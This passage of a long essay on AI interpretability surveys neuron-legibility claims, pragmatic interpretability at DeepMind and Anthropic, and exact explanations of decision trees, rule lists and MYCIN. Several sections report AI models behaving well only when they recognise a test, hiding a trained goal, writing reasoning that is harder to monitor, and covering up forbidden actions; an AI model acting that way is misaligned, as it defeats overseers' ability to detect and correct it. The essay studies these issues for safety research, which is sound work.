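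The figure of 99 to 100 per cent applies to the improved version, not the network people originally studied. When Cammarata retrains the original design, its deep layers are still messy, although he says that even the least legible neurons he could find had only expanded to cover neighbouring concepts. The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that a network of this size has to mix unrelated things. It is weaker evidence about networks already in use, which may have flaws of their own.

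### From pictures to language models

Language models had looked even less promising. In a 2023 Anthropic study, a rater scored neurons in a small model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, gave very different results. He treats the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity separately and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these ends have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard for success have changed. He also says that the share depends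 on how many weak responses one includes and on what one counts as a single thing.

In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches. The history makes sense in hindsight, but a reader who knew only that the neuron had begun with "iy" could hardly have predicted what it would end up detecting. An explanation of why several things share a neuron is therefore less useful than a description that lets a reader predict which things will share it.

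Cammarata says that he and his colleagues found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promised the details in a companion paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters, so the claim about the largest models still rests mainly on the essay.

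The companion does report tests of prediction. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what a neuron does. Another AI model then used the description to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a rough description can pass it. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, the description "places in America" would separate them from most random text. Only near misses, such as passages about Utah, would show that the description was too broad.

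In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back the values that the judge had worked out from the description. For strong activity, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They also used descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, or word fragments. Both results would be unlikely if the descriptions were only convincing stories about examples the agents had already seen.

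Tigges and colleagues also found that most neuron activity matters little to the model's predictions. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its average prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. As with approximate stand-ins, a small average increase can hide serious errors on rare inputs. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role connected with tornadoes.

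Research from outside Goodfire also supports this argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and used them to trace circuits. Their result is about how many neurons are needed, and those neurons might still be hard to read.

If neurons are good enough, researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder. Rudin's warning about approximate replacements doesn't apply either, because neurons are part of the network itself, though a description of a neuron can still be wrong. The view that neurons are good enough also puts Cammarata at odds with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who expect the relevant features to lie elsewhere, but both sides agree that the network contains parts worth finding.

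### Hunch or breakthrough

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the 26,000-word essay about neurons and that a prominent researcher there called it a "major moment in scientific history". According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire gains financially if people believe that networks are legible, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat the audits, though it isn't evidence that the audits are wrong.

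Several specialists were unimpressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts had defended interpretability against its sceptics the year before, in a paper for a meeting that Goodfire helped organise, so he can't be dismissed as hostile to the field. "Hunch" seems a fair description of the essay's broadest claims, and Cammarata's own label is similar. It fits the companion paper less well, because that paper contains measurements others can check. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall prospects of interpretability.

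Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This seems to contradict Cammarata, perhaps because the two are counting different things. Suppose 1,000 neurons feed into 1,000 others, which makes a million connections. A researcher could label all 2,000 neurons but know what only 100 of the connections contribute, which is 0.01 per cent of them. On this reading, Hilton is warning that a list of labels falls far short of an account of the computation.

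Cammarata has conceded part of this. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, he says that some people have taken his claims too far, that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. The compositional requirement is about that last question. In the parcel network, correct descriptions of p and q still left the reader with a false idea of the price.

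The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different worry, about the texts on which Goodfire tested its descriptions. It argues that the choice of texts is crucial because people want interpretability in order to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It suggests trying the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to break the model's safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Even an accurate description of a neuron that fires on the word "Colorado" in a question about Colorado may fail that standard.

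### Legible neurons and legible rules

A decision tree would score 100 per cent on a count of legible parts. A random forest would too, yet Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability. Cammarata's percentages concern networks, so applying Breiman's grade to them is an inference, but it suggests that a network whose neurons were all legible might be only as interpretable as a random forest.

The forest also meets the requirement that explanations of the parts together account for the whole. "Blood pressure over 150" describes a test exactly, so replacing every test in the forest with its description and then taking the vote would leave every prediction unchanged. A person still can't follow this explanation of the parts, even though it is faithful and complete.

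A single prediction is likely to involve more parts in a network than in a forest. A case follows one short path through each tree of a forest, but a network of a million neurons would still have 78,000 active for one prediction with 92.2 per cent switched off. Most of those 78,000 may matter little for any particular question.

Neurons do have one advantage over the rules in a forest. Each tree starts from the raw inputs, so trees can't share intermediate results. In a network, many later neurons can use the output of a neuron for Colorado, and a reader who has learned what that neuron does can use that knowledge wherever it appears. If groups of neurons also form larger parts, each with its own description, the reader could work with a few large parts and look inside one only when necessary, much as programmers read long programs. Cammarata's audits make this more plausible because they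 suggest that the smallest parts are sound, but they don't show that the larger parts exist.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the damage a description could repair when a neuron was missing. A stronger test would replace thousands of neurons at once with values worked out from their descriptions, and check whether the network behaved as before. Errors that are harmless in one neuron might build up, as they did in the chain of 50 parts. Even if the network passed, it would only have matched the forest. To learn whether the descriptions help human readers, researchers would have to ask people who have read them to predict what the network will do on inputs they have never seen.

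## The argument for judging interpretations by the tasks they serve

Researchers who work with rules have already tested human readers by giving them an explanation and having them use it. Such tests are based on the view that an interpretation should be judged by what it lets someone do. Since 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reorganised much of their interpretability research around a similar idea.

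### Rules that had to teach somebody something

In 1988 Donald Michie distinguished three kinds of machine learner. A weak one makes better predictions as it sees more data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong one also teaches the result to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the data alone, as *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) explains. Any program that learns a decision tree and prints it is a strong learner. To find out whether it is also ultra-strong, a researcher has to test people who read the tree. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the ultra-strong standard for AI systems that do research, noting that language models can write persuasive explanations that misstate the basis of their conclusions.

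Muggleton and colleagues gave the first demonstration in 2018, using a program that learns logical rules from examples. The program learned a relational concept, one about how things are connected rather than what each is like. Participants couldn't work out the concept from the examples, but they applied it correctly to new cases after reading the program's definition. So some ideas are hard to discover but easy to use. If a neural network has learned such ideas, an interpretation that let people learn them too would be worth having.

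A second study was less encouraging. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, because many people already play the original too well to improve. In their Island Game, a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rule for winning in two, for example, is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs, so the player can complete the other.

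Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five for each distance from a win. They then practised on nine more and saw the right answers. One group also saw explanations generated from the learned rules. Finally, everybody faced rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. Ai and colleagues define the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

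If the self-taught group averaged 9 right out of 15 and the group given the explanation averaged 7, the effect would be about −13 percentage points, and the explanation would count as harmful.

Both kinds of effect occurred. People did significantly better than the self-taught when the rules fell within what Ai and colleagues call a cognitive window, and significantly worse when the rules fell outside it. The window has two limits. One is on how much a person must search through to learn the rules. If a group of people can take in at most n rules, the limit is

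B = mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of terms a rule can use, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. Each rule needs a template, a term for its conclusion and a term for each condition. With four templates, three terms and two conditions, there are 108 possible single rules, 11,664 possible pairs of rules and about 1.26 million possible sets of three.

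The other limit is on the work of applying the rules, which Ai and colleagues estimate by counting the symbols a person would have to process. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares, and finding a single legal move from it means processing 34. They predict that an explanation won't help if applying it takes as much work as finding the move from the basic rules of the game. Counting pairs is useful because it saves the player from imagining every reply. Both limits are conjectures that the trials support, and the first depends on who is learning, so rules that confuse a beginner might help an expert.

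The harmful explanations were correct, because the game has no noise and the program had learned how to win it. An auditor who reads a correct account of a neural network could therefore do worse than one who reads nothing, and counting the network's legible neurons would not reveal this.

### What DeepMind learned from a simple baseline

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged them by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activity from a given number of active features. The error was never zero, and nobody knew how small it had to be before the features were good enough for any purpose. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

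The team then began to give the autoencoders jobs. One was to detect harmful intent in what users wrote, and in March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at this than a simple linear probe. Such a probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers that make up the model's activity at some point. Training chooses a weight for each number, which together make up w, and a constant b. A high score means "harmful". A classifier built on an autoencoder does the same with a few of the autoencoder's features in place of the raw numbers. A person can read those features, and the team had expected a readable classifier to hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of input. By and large it didn't. One possible reason is that an autoencoder loses whatever it fails to rebuild, while a probe on the raw activity can still use it.

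This result covers only a case in which the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect and could collect examples of it. Nanda reports that sparse autoencoders are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model and need hypotheses. For instance, they have helped reveal a goal that a model had been trained to hide. A team might have judged the features worthless or highly successful, depending on whether it had tried only detection or only the search for hypotheses.

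In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues advise researchers to choose a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI safe, and then a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards that step. They say researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and design new ones only when those fail. The team also allows work driven by curiosity, but aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising and expects the work to prove useful on some task eventually.

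Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on prompts such as "you're in a test" with its activity on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user":

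v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then steered the model by subtracting v from its activity during the alignment tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, and Nanda says that aiming to understand the whole model contributed nothing.

The 8 per cent is harder to interpret than the 0. Subtracting v is meant to make the model less likely to think it is being tested, but it may also change other things, so some of the bad behaviour could be a side effect. One could check this by subtracting random vectors of the same length and seeing whether the model misbehaves as often. Even so, the result gave Anthropic enough reason not to trust the 0.

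Nanda doesn't mention Michie, and their standards differ. Michie wanted a person to learn something that improved their own performance. Subtracting a steering vector can pass a proxy task even if nobody has learned how the model recognises a test. By Michie's standard, the subtraction is a useful tool, but its users have learned very little from it.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that this focus has changed substantially over the past year. The team now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

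Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, people will have to look for it in the models' internal activity.

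AI systems, including Claude, have also behaved badly. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits aimed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such behaviour, an investigator wants to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. These questions concern one event, so an answer doesn't have to cover the whole network. Anthropic also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's behaviour, which is a more general question.

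Basic research continues on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but it no longer focuses mainly on breaking the network into its parts. An example is the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many such tables, taken at different positions in a text, into one map for each layer. Suppose someone asks a model for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A good lens might show "France" in the middle layers, even if the model writes only "the euro".

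Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens. Some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. The new lens therefore sorts the model's activity into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give them. In practice it mostly discards the clusters that read out badly. It reveals intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary. Ayonrinde is also one of the philosophers of explanation from the previous section, who wanted accounts that match a network's intermediate values. The lens partly does this because it identifies an intermediate value, but it doesn't explain how the network computed that value.

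### Success that depends on the format

A method may pass a task for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it used live websites. At each step the model received a list of possible actions and had to choose one. It made up 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions instead of choosing from the list, for example by typing into a search box that the page didn't have.

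A linear probe could predict these inventions before the model had written a word. Given one invented action and one valid one, it rated the invented one as more likely to be invented about 80 per cent of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the inventions and broke 7 per cent of the valid actions. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering would fix about 574 inventions and break about 98 valid actions, cutting the share of bad actions from about a third to a tenth.

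Then Aghzal and colleagues made a minor change to how the prompt listed the actions, and steering along the same direction lost much of its effect because the direction was tied to the format. Attempts to find the mechanism were less successful. Strengthening or weakening the components that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9 per cent of the inventions, and ready-made sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features that guided the inventions. The model also relied on different information for different choices. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its record of past actions when the researchers corrupted the list.

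On the original task, the probe direction did far better than the component analysis. But a developer who relied on the direction might have lost much of its protection after a routine redesign of the prompt. Nanda and his colleagues answer that researchers should attack their own results and try them on different data. A second prompt format counts as another task, and the direction did badly on it.

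This answer depends on someone thinking of the right variation, and nobody can try every way of altering a prompt. With a correct account of why the model invents actions, researchers would know which alterations matter and could test those. People who want explanations as well as tools can make this point and still accept all of DeepMind's tests.

### Proxies for tasks and proxies for size

Counting leaves or active features is a poor way to measure understanding, and a proxy task may have the same flaw. *A Pragmatic Vision* gives an example that counts against its own approach. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every model that deceives more carefully. If researchers compete for the best score, they will tend to produce such detectors.

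Tasks do have an advantage over counts, because the result of a task can prove the researcher wrong. No observation could show that a five-leaf tree is less understandable than a four-line list. Nanda's team expected readable classifiers to cope better with unfamiliar data, and the experiment contradicted them. They had not faced that risk when they were improving the reconstruction score.

The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would increase confidence in progress towards the larger goal. This is sensible, but it relies on judgement, and in early 2024 the same people could have said that a lower reconstruction error would make them more confident. The check is therefore most useful when someone who doubts the method applies it.

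The choice of task also determines whether a false explanation can pass. A researcher who believed the false formula for the lender's neuron in the previous section would predict every decision correctly but could fail to predict the effect of an edit. If people plan to use an interpretation to edit or repair a model, they should test it on such changes too. Accuracy about the mechanism matters less if the interpretation is used only for an alarm that has to go off at the right time.

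### Dangers without a test case

Researchers cannot measure how well a method detects a behaviour until a model that shows it is available. Nanda acknowledges that the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 became possible only recently, because earlier models weren't good enough at recognising tests. Before then, a team that accepted only measurable problems would have had little to work on. The models that people worry about most do not exist yet, and *A Pragmatic Vision* concedes that they will differ from today's in many ways.

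One reply is to create the danger deliberately, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did when they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams who didn't know the goal try to find it. According to the March 2025 paper highlights in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a team that could only send the model ordinary prompts failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, examining the features of a sparse autoencoder and analysing data were among the most effective. The exercise tests understanding directly, since the auditors have to identify the model's goal. The same summary points out two weaknesses. The model had been trained to conceal its goal, and the artificial documents used in training made the goal's source easier to find than it would be in a real model, where a bad goal might develop from many diffuse influences.

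*A Pragmatic Vision* praises this exercise as a proxy task about understanding, but leaves specially constructed models off its list of dependable settings for exploration because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. The team holds projects on such models to a higher standard of proof. This caution is reasonable, but constructed models may be the only ones available for studying a danger that hasn't occurred yet.

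Another reply is that Anthropic's investigators now have real incidents to explain, which DeepMind's critics could not have counted on in 2025. However, these incidents are a biased sample because they include only what somebody noticed. A model that hid its behaviour well would leave no incident to investigate, and that is the case where people most want a method that works.

### Why some still want the whole mechanism

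Nanda describes the old ambition as reverse-engineering a model completely "so we can say for sure there's no deception there". He thinks this is too narrow a reason for doing interpretability, and many less ambitious uses don't need that certainty. But passing any number of tasks can't provide it, because each task covers only the inputs somebody tried. A guarantee about all inputs would have to come from the network's structure.

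Historically, researchers often couldn't say what a discovery would be good for until they had made it, so requiring every project to aim at a known problem may exclude the most important ones. Cammarata spent many months on neurons before concluding that networks are legible, and a two-week limit like that of DeepMind's team might have stopped him. The team allows an extension and lets researchers choose a task after they have found something, but the limit still favours ideas that show promise quickly.

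An experiment on people supports part of this argument. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pair of tasks for which explanations given during the first improved people's comprehension when they went on to learn the second. Measuring performance only on the first task would have missed this benefit. Explanations can thus have delayed value, though the delay in the experiment was short and the researchers chose the second task. The result does not show whether a decade of work on circuits will have a similar effect.

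Nanda and his colleagues argue that ambitious reverse-engineering deserves a smaller share of interpretability effort, though they don't want it to stop and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. In 2025 it still had the larger share. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working on it, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 were working on pragmatic interpretability. Anthropic's change of priorities has probably narrowed the gap since then.

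The two camps could settle some of this with a contest. One team would spend a year decomposing a model without knowing what anyone would ask about it. A second team would start with only the same model and some probes and prompts. A third party would then give both teams problems they hadn't seen, including finding hidden goals and predicting the effects of changes to the network. If full understanding is worth the effort, the first team should do better on these problems. The third party would also record how long each team took, since an investigator explaining an incident may have only a few days.

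## Do readable rules add up to an understood model?

To understand a neural network part by part, researchers first have to find out what each part does. They can skip this step with decision lists, trees and hand-written rules, because the parts are already readable. We can therefore use these models to see how much is left to understand once we know what each part does.

### A reason that no single line contains

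The following list uses three yes-or-no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

1. If x1 and x2, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if x3, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, predict 1.

Suppose x1 is 0 and the other two inputs are 1. Line 1 doesn't apply, line 2 does, and the prediction is 0. x3 = 1 doesn't guarantee that prediction, because if x1 were also 1, line 1 would apply and the prediction would be 1. A reader who looks at line 2 for an explanation will probably miss this and conclude that the prediction is 0 because x3 is 1.

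The sufficient reason is x1 = 0 together with x3 = 1, because these two values guarantee the prediction. Only x2 is left over, so there are two cases to check:

- If x2 is 0, line 1 fails and line 2 predicts 0.
- If x2 is 1, line 1 still fails, because x1 is 0, and line 2 predicts 0.

Both values are necessary, because changing x1 gives the input (1, 1, 1), changing x3 gives (0, 1, 0), and the output for both is 1. One of the two values in the reason therefore comes from a line that didn't apply. Rudin's loan rules avoid this problem because they all predict refusal, so no rule can overturn another.

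Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, describe a procedure that a person could follow by hand. One writes down the conditions of the line that applied, then goes back through the earlier lines that predict something else and notes the first condition that stopped each of them. For the list above, this gives x3 = 1 and x1 = 0, which is right. The procedure always gives a correct reason, but the reason can be longer than necessary. They show this with a list that has seven inputs. Four are enough:

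1. If x1 and x3, predict 0.
2. Otherwise, if x2 and x4, predict 1.
3. Otherwise, if x1, predict 0.
4. Otherwise, if x2, predict 1.
5. Otherwise, predict 0.

Suppose x1 is 0 and the rest are 1. Line 2 applies, and the procedure gives x2 = 1, x4 = 1 and x1 = 0. But x4 makes no difference here. If it were 0, line 3 would not apply because x1 is 0, and line 4 would still predict 1. To notice this, the reader has to study the lines after line 2. The reader also can't ignore x4 in every case, because it decides the outcome when x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0.

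### Paths that test more than they need

In a tree, the tests on a path always guarantee its prediction because there are no earlier lines that could overturn it. But some of the tests may be irrelevant, as when the lender's tree tested for a job before approving someone who had savings.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a larger example, a tree for noughts and crosses that uses five facts about where X has played. For one position the answers are no, no, yes, no, yes. The path tests all five and predicts 1. Yet the third and fifth answers are enough, because the tree predicts 1 for all eight combinations of the other three. Both are needed, because changing either one alone changes the prediction to 0. An algorithm designed to find the best small tree produced this one, so the extra tests aren't a sign of a poor learning algorithm.

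Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can test all m input features when a single one suffices for the prediction. For example, a tree that predicts "fire" if any of m alarms is ringing must check every alarm before it can predict "no fire". If only the last alarm it checks is ringing, the path to "fire" contains m tests, but that one alarm is a sufficient reason for the prediction. Checking the alarms in a different order only changes which alarm comes last, so no rearrangement of the tree removes the problem.

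Izza and colleagues also proved that trees can avoid redundant paths only for a very restricted class of functions. They worry that in medicine, unnecessary conditions could draw a doctor's attention away from the symptoms that matter.

### How much of a typical explanation is unnecessary

To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev took trees and lists learned from public data sets and wrote down the explanation that a person would read off for each case. For a tree this was the path, and for a list it was the result of the manual procedure. Software then removed conditions until no more could go. They define

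redundancy = conditions removed ÷ conditions in the original explanation

so an explanation that shrinks from five conditions to two has a redundancy of 60 per cent.

On the worst data sets, average redundancy reached about 60 per cent for trees from the company Interpretable AI, which were at most six or eight levels deep, and about 50 per cent for lists from CN2, a rule-learning program from the 1980s. ITI, an older tree learner, did worse than either. On many data sets, at least some cases had no redundancy. Some explanations, though, lost 80 per cent or more of their conditions.

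A published decision tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease has paths with 19 tests. On one of them, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found at least 10 tests that the diagnosis didn't need. They found these by hand because they couldn't get the tree in a form that their software could read. This weakens their claim that the average reader couldn't work out which tests are needed, but only slightly, because they aren't average readers. Their experiments measure how many unneeded tests a path contains. They didn't ask anyone else to look for those tests, so their claim about what people would overlook is a reasonable guess.

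### Can the prediction change at all?

People often want to know what would have led to a different decision. For a decision list, even finding out whether any input would do so can be very hard. Suppose a list predicts whether a dinner party will succeed:

1. If neither Ann nor Bob comes, predict failure.
2. Otherwise, if Ann comes without Cat, predict failure.
3. Otherwise, if Bob and Cat both come, predict failure.
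4. Otherwise, predict success.

If nobody comes, line 1 predicts failure. The prediction changes if Ann and Cat come without Bob, because that combination gets past the first three lines. With three possible guests, one can find this by trying all eight combinations, but with 50 there are about a million billion.

Finding a combination that gets past every line is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete once each line can mention three guests. A proposed solution is quick to check, but the problem is at least as hard as any other with that property, and no known method solves every case quickly. Deciding whether a list's prediction can change is therefore at least as hard. It is also in NP, because anyone can quickly check a suggested change by running it through the list. The proof by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev uses this idea with a few extra lines, and other researchers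 have proved related hardness results for finding circuits in neural networks.

Every line of the dinner list except the last predicts failure, so the prediction can change only if the list sometimes predicts success. If a lender published a long list of this kind, an applicant could understand every line and still be unable to tell whether the lender would ever approve anyone.

Trees don't have this difficulty, because each possible outcome appears at a leaf and a reader can look for a leaf with the other answer. But converting the list into a tree doesn't always work, because for some short lists every equivalent tree is enormous.

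Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's conclusion that interpretability is "unattainable" for such questions about lists is too strong for short lists. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as lists grow, and a person can still work through a four-line list about a dinner party.

### Three replies on behalf of readable models

An explanation with redundant conditions is still correct. A doctor who reads all 19 tests on the path learns that any patient with those results gets the same diagnosis, whereas "because x3 is 1" was false as a general rule. The extra conditions waste the doctor's attention and may suggest that a test matters when it doesn't, but they can't make the doctor mispredict the tree's diagnosis for a patient who meets them all.

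Software can also remove the redundancy. In the experiments on trees and lists, each check took a small fraction of a second on a laptop. The method is simple for trees. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an example of a tree that predicts 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 and x4 are both 1. When x2 is 0 and the other inputs are 1, the tree tests all four inputs before predicting 1. The program drops one of these tests and checks whether the rest still rule out every leaf that predicts 0. If they do, the dropped test was unnecessary. Here every path to a 0 includes either x3 = 0 or x4 = 0, so the program can drop the tests on x1 and x2. A person given the shorter reason can confirm it by checking the same leaves, which is easier than finding it.

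Readers need a program to explain even readable models, which slightly weakens the case for them, but exact explanations are still easier to compute for these models than for large neural networks. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, acknowledges that the best-known limitation of exact explanation methods is that they scale poorly to complex models. A bank that uses a small tree can give each applicant an exact, short reason with very little computation, which is generally not possible with a large neural network.

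One could still reply that a short reason is only one kind of understanding. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a model comprehensible if a person can find sufficient and irreducible reasons by inspecting it. Fürnkranz and colleagues use a definition based on whether people apply the model correctly to new cases. Someone could apply the three-line list without a mistake and still give the wrong reason for its predictions, because they understand how to use the list but not which inputs its answer depends on.

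A short reason also leaves out the steps of the computation. The noughts-and-crosses tree checks x1 first, so its path describes the computation more faithfully, and an engineer looking for a fault in the program needs that path. Someone who wants to know what could have been different needs the short reason.

Even the shortest reason depends on which inputs are possible. Suppose that in the three-line list x1 means "under 12" and x2 means "retired". Nobody is both, so line 1 never applies, and "because x3 is 1" becomes a complete reason. The list doesn't contain that fact, so the reader has to know it already.

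### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, identified the likely causes of infections and recommended drugs, using rules its builders had written with the help of experts. MYCIN solved problems well, so researchers built GUIDON to teach its rules to medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), Clancey reports that the rules explained little to a student.

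MYCIN could already describe its own steps. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences). When the user typed WHY, it printed the rule that a patient who isn't a compromised host isn't immunosuppressed. Another WHY produced the rule that a patient who isn't immunosuppressed hasn't received corticosteroids. A third produced the rule that E. coli and two other kinds of bacteria are possible causes of meningitis if the infection is bacterial, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids.

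These answers match what the program did, but a student could read all of them without learning why steroid use is evidence of those bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN had no record of this. Similarly, one rule forbids the drug tetracycline for children under eight. The drug is forbidden because it settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A student who knows only the rule can follow it, but has no basis for deciding whether to break it when a child's life is at risk.

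Clancey found that the rules also hid the experts' plan for making a diagnosis. One MYCIN rule begins by requiring that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The order of these two conditions makes no logical difference, but checking age first stops the program from asking about a small child's drinking. Rule authors often had a good reason for the order they chose, but MYCIN couldn't explain it.

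However, MYCIN tried the rules themselves in the order people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had typed in the alcoholism rule earlier. A student trying to learn a doctor's strategy from the sequence of questions could not tell from the rules which choices were meaningful and which were accidental.

Clancey writes that when asked why a rule they followed was correct, doctors often couldn't say, or justified it slowly and tentatively. Experience had taught them to go straight from the evidence to the conclusion.

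Adding all the missing steps to the rules would not have been a good fix either. Doctors usually can't observe how bacteria entered the body, and they often infer it from the diagnosis. A program that had to establish every causal step first would get stuck on questions nobody could answer. Clancey suspected that one set of rules might not be able to serve both as an efficient way to reach a diagnosis and as a model of the disease. A later program, NEOMYCIN, separates the diagnostic procedure from the medical facts, so a student can study the procedure directly (Clancey, 1986).

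A rule's written justification can be wrong. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, though the sign is still useful. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) describes a rule's justification as a design rationale, written after the fact, that helps later readers interpret and improve the rule. He had earlier treated it as an objective account of why the rule is correct.

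### Shapiro's chess problem

MYCIN's builders at least chose terms that doctors use. A learning program may combine even familiar terms in ways that no expert recognises. Donald Michie described a decision tree for a chess ending that was entirely correct and efficient but meant nothing to chess experts. He called it "just a total blackout", as Gaines quotes him in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*.

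Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, looked for a way to learn trees that experts could follow. His main test was a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. The task was to decide which of the 209,718 legal positions White can win.

In structured induction, Shapiro's method, a chess expert first names the questions that matter most. If a programmer can't easily write code to answer one of them, it becomes a sub-problem, and the expert breaks it into simpler questions until each one is easy to program. Starting with the lowest sub-problems, the learning program builds a small tree for each from examples the expert supplies, and the expert corrects the tree with further examples. The finished tree gets a name and serves as a single test in the tree above. Shapiro allowed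 no more than seven tests in any tree.

The resulting nine trees, on four levels with 108 nodes in total, classified every position correctly. The top tree applies five tests in a fixed order.

| Question | Answer if yes | Positions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a simple delay to the pawn's promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does Black control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
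| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer threat? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

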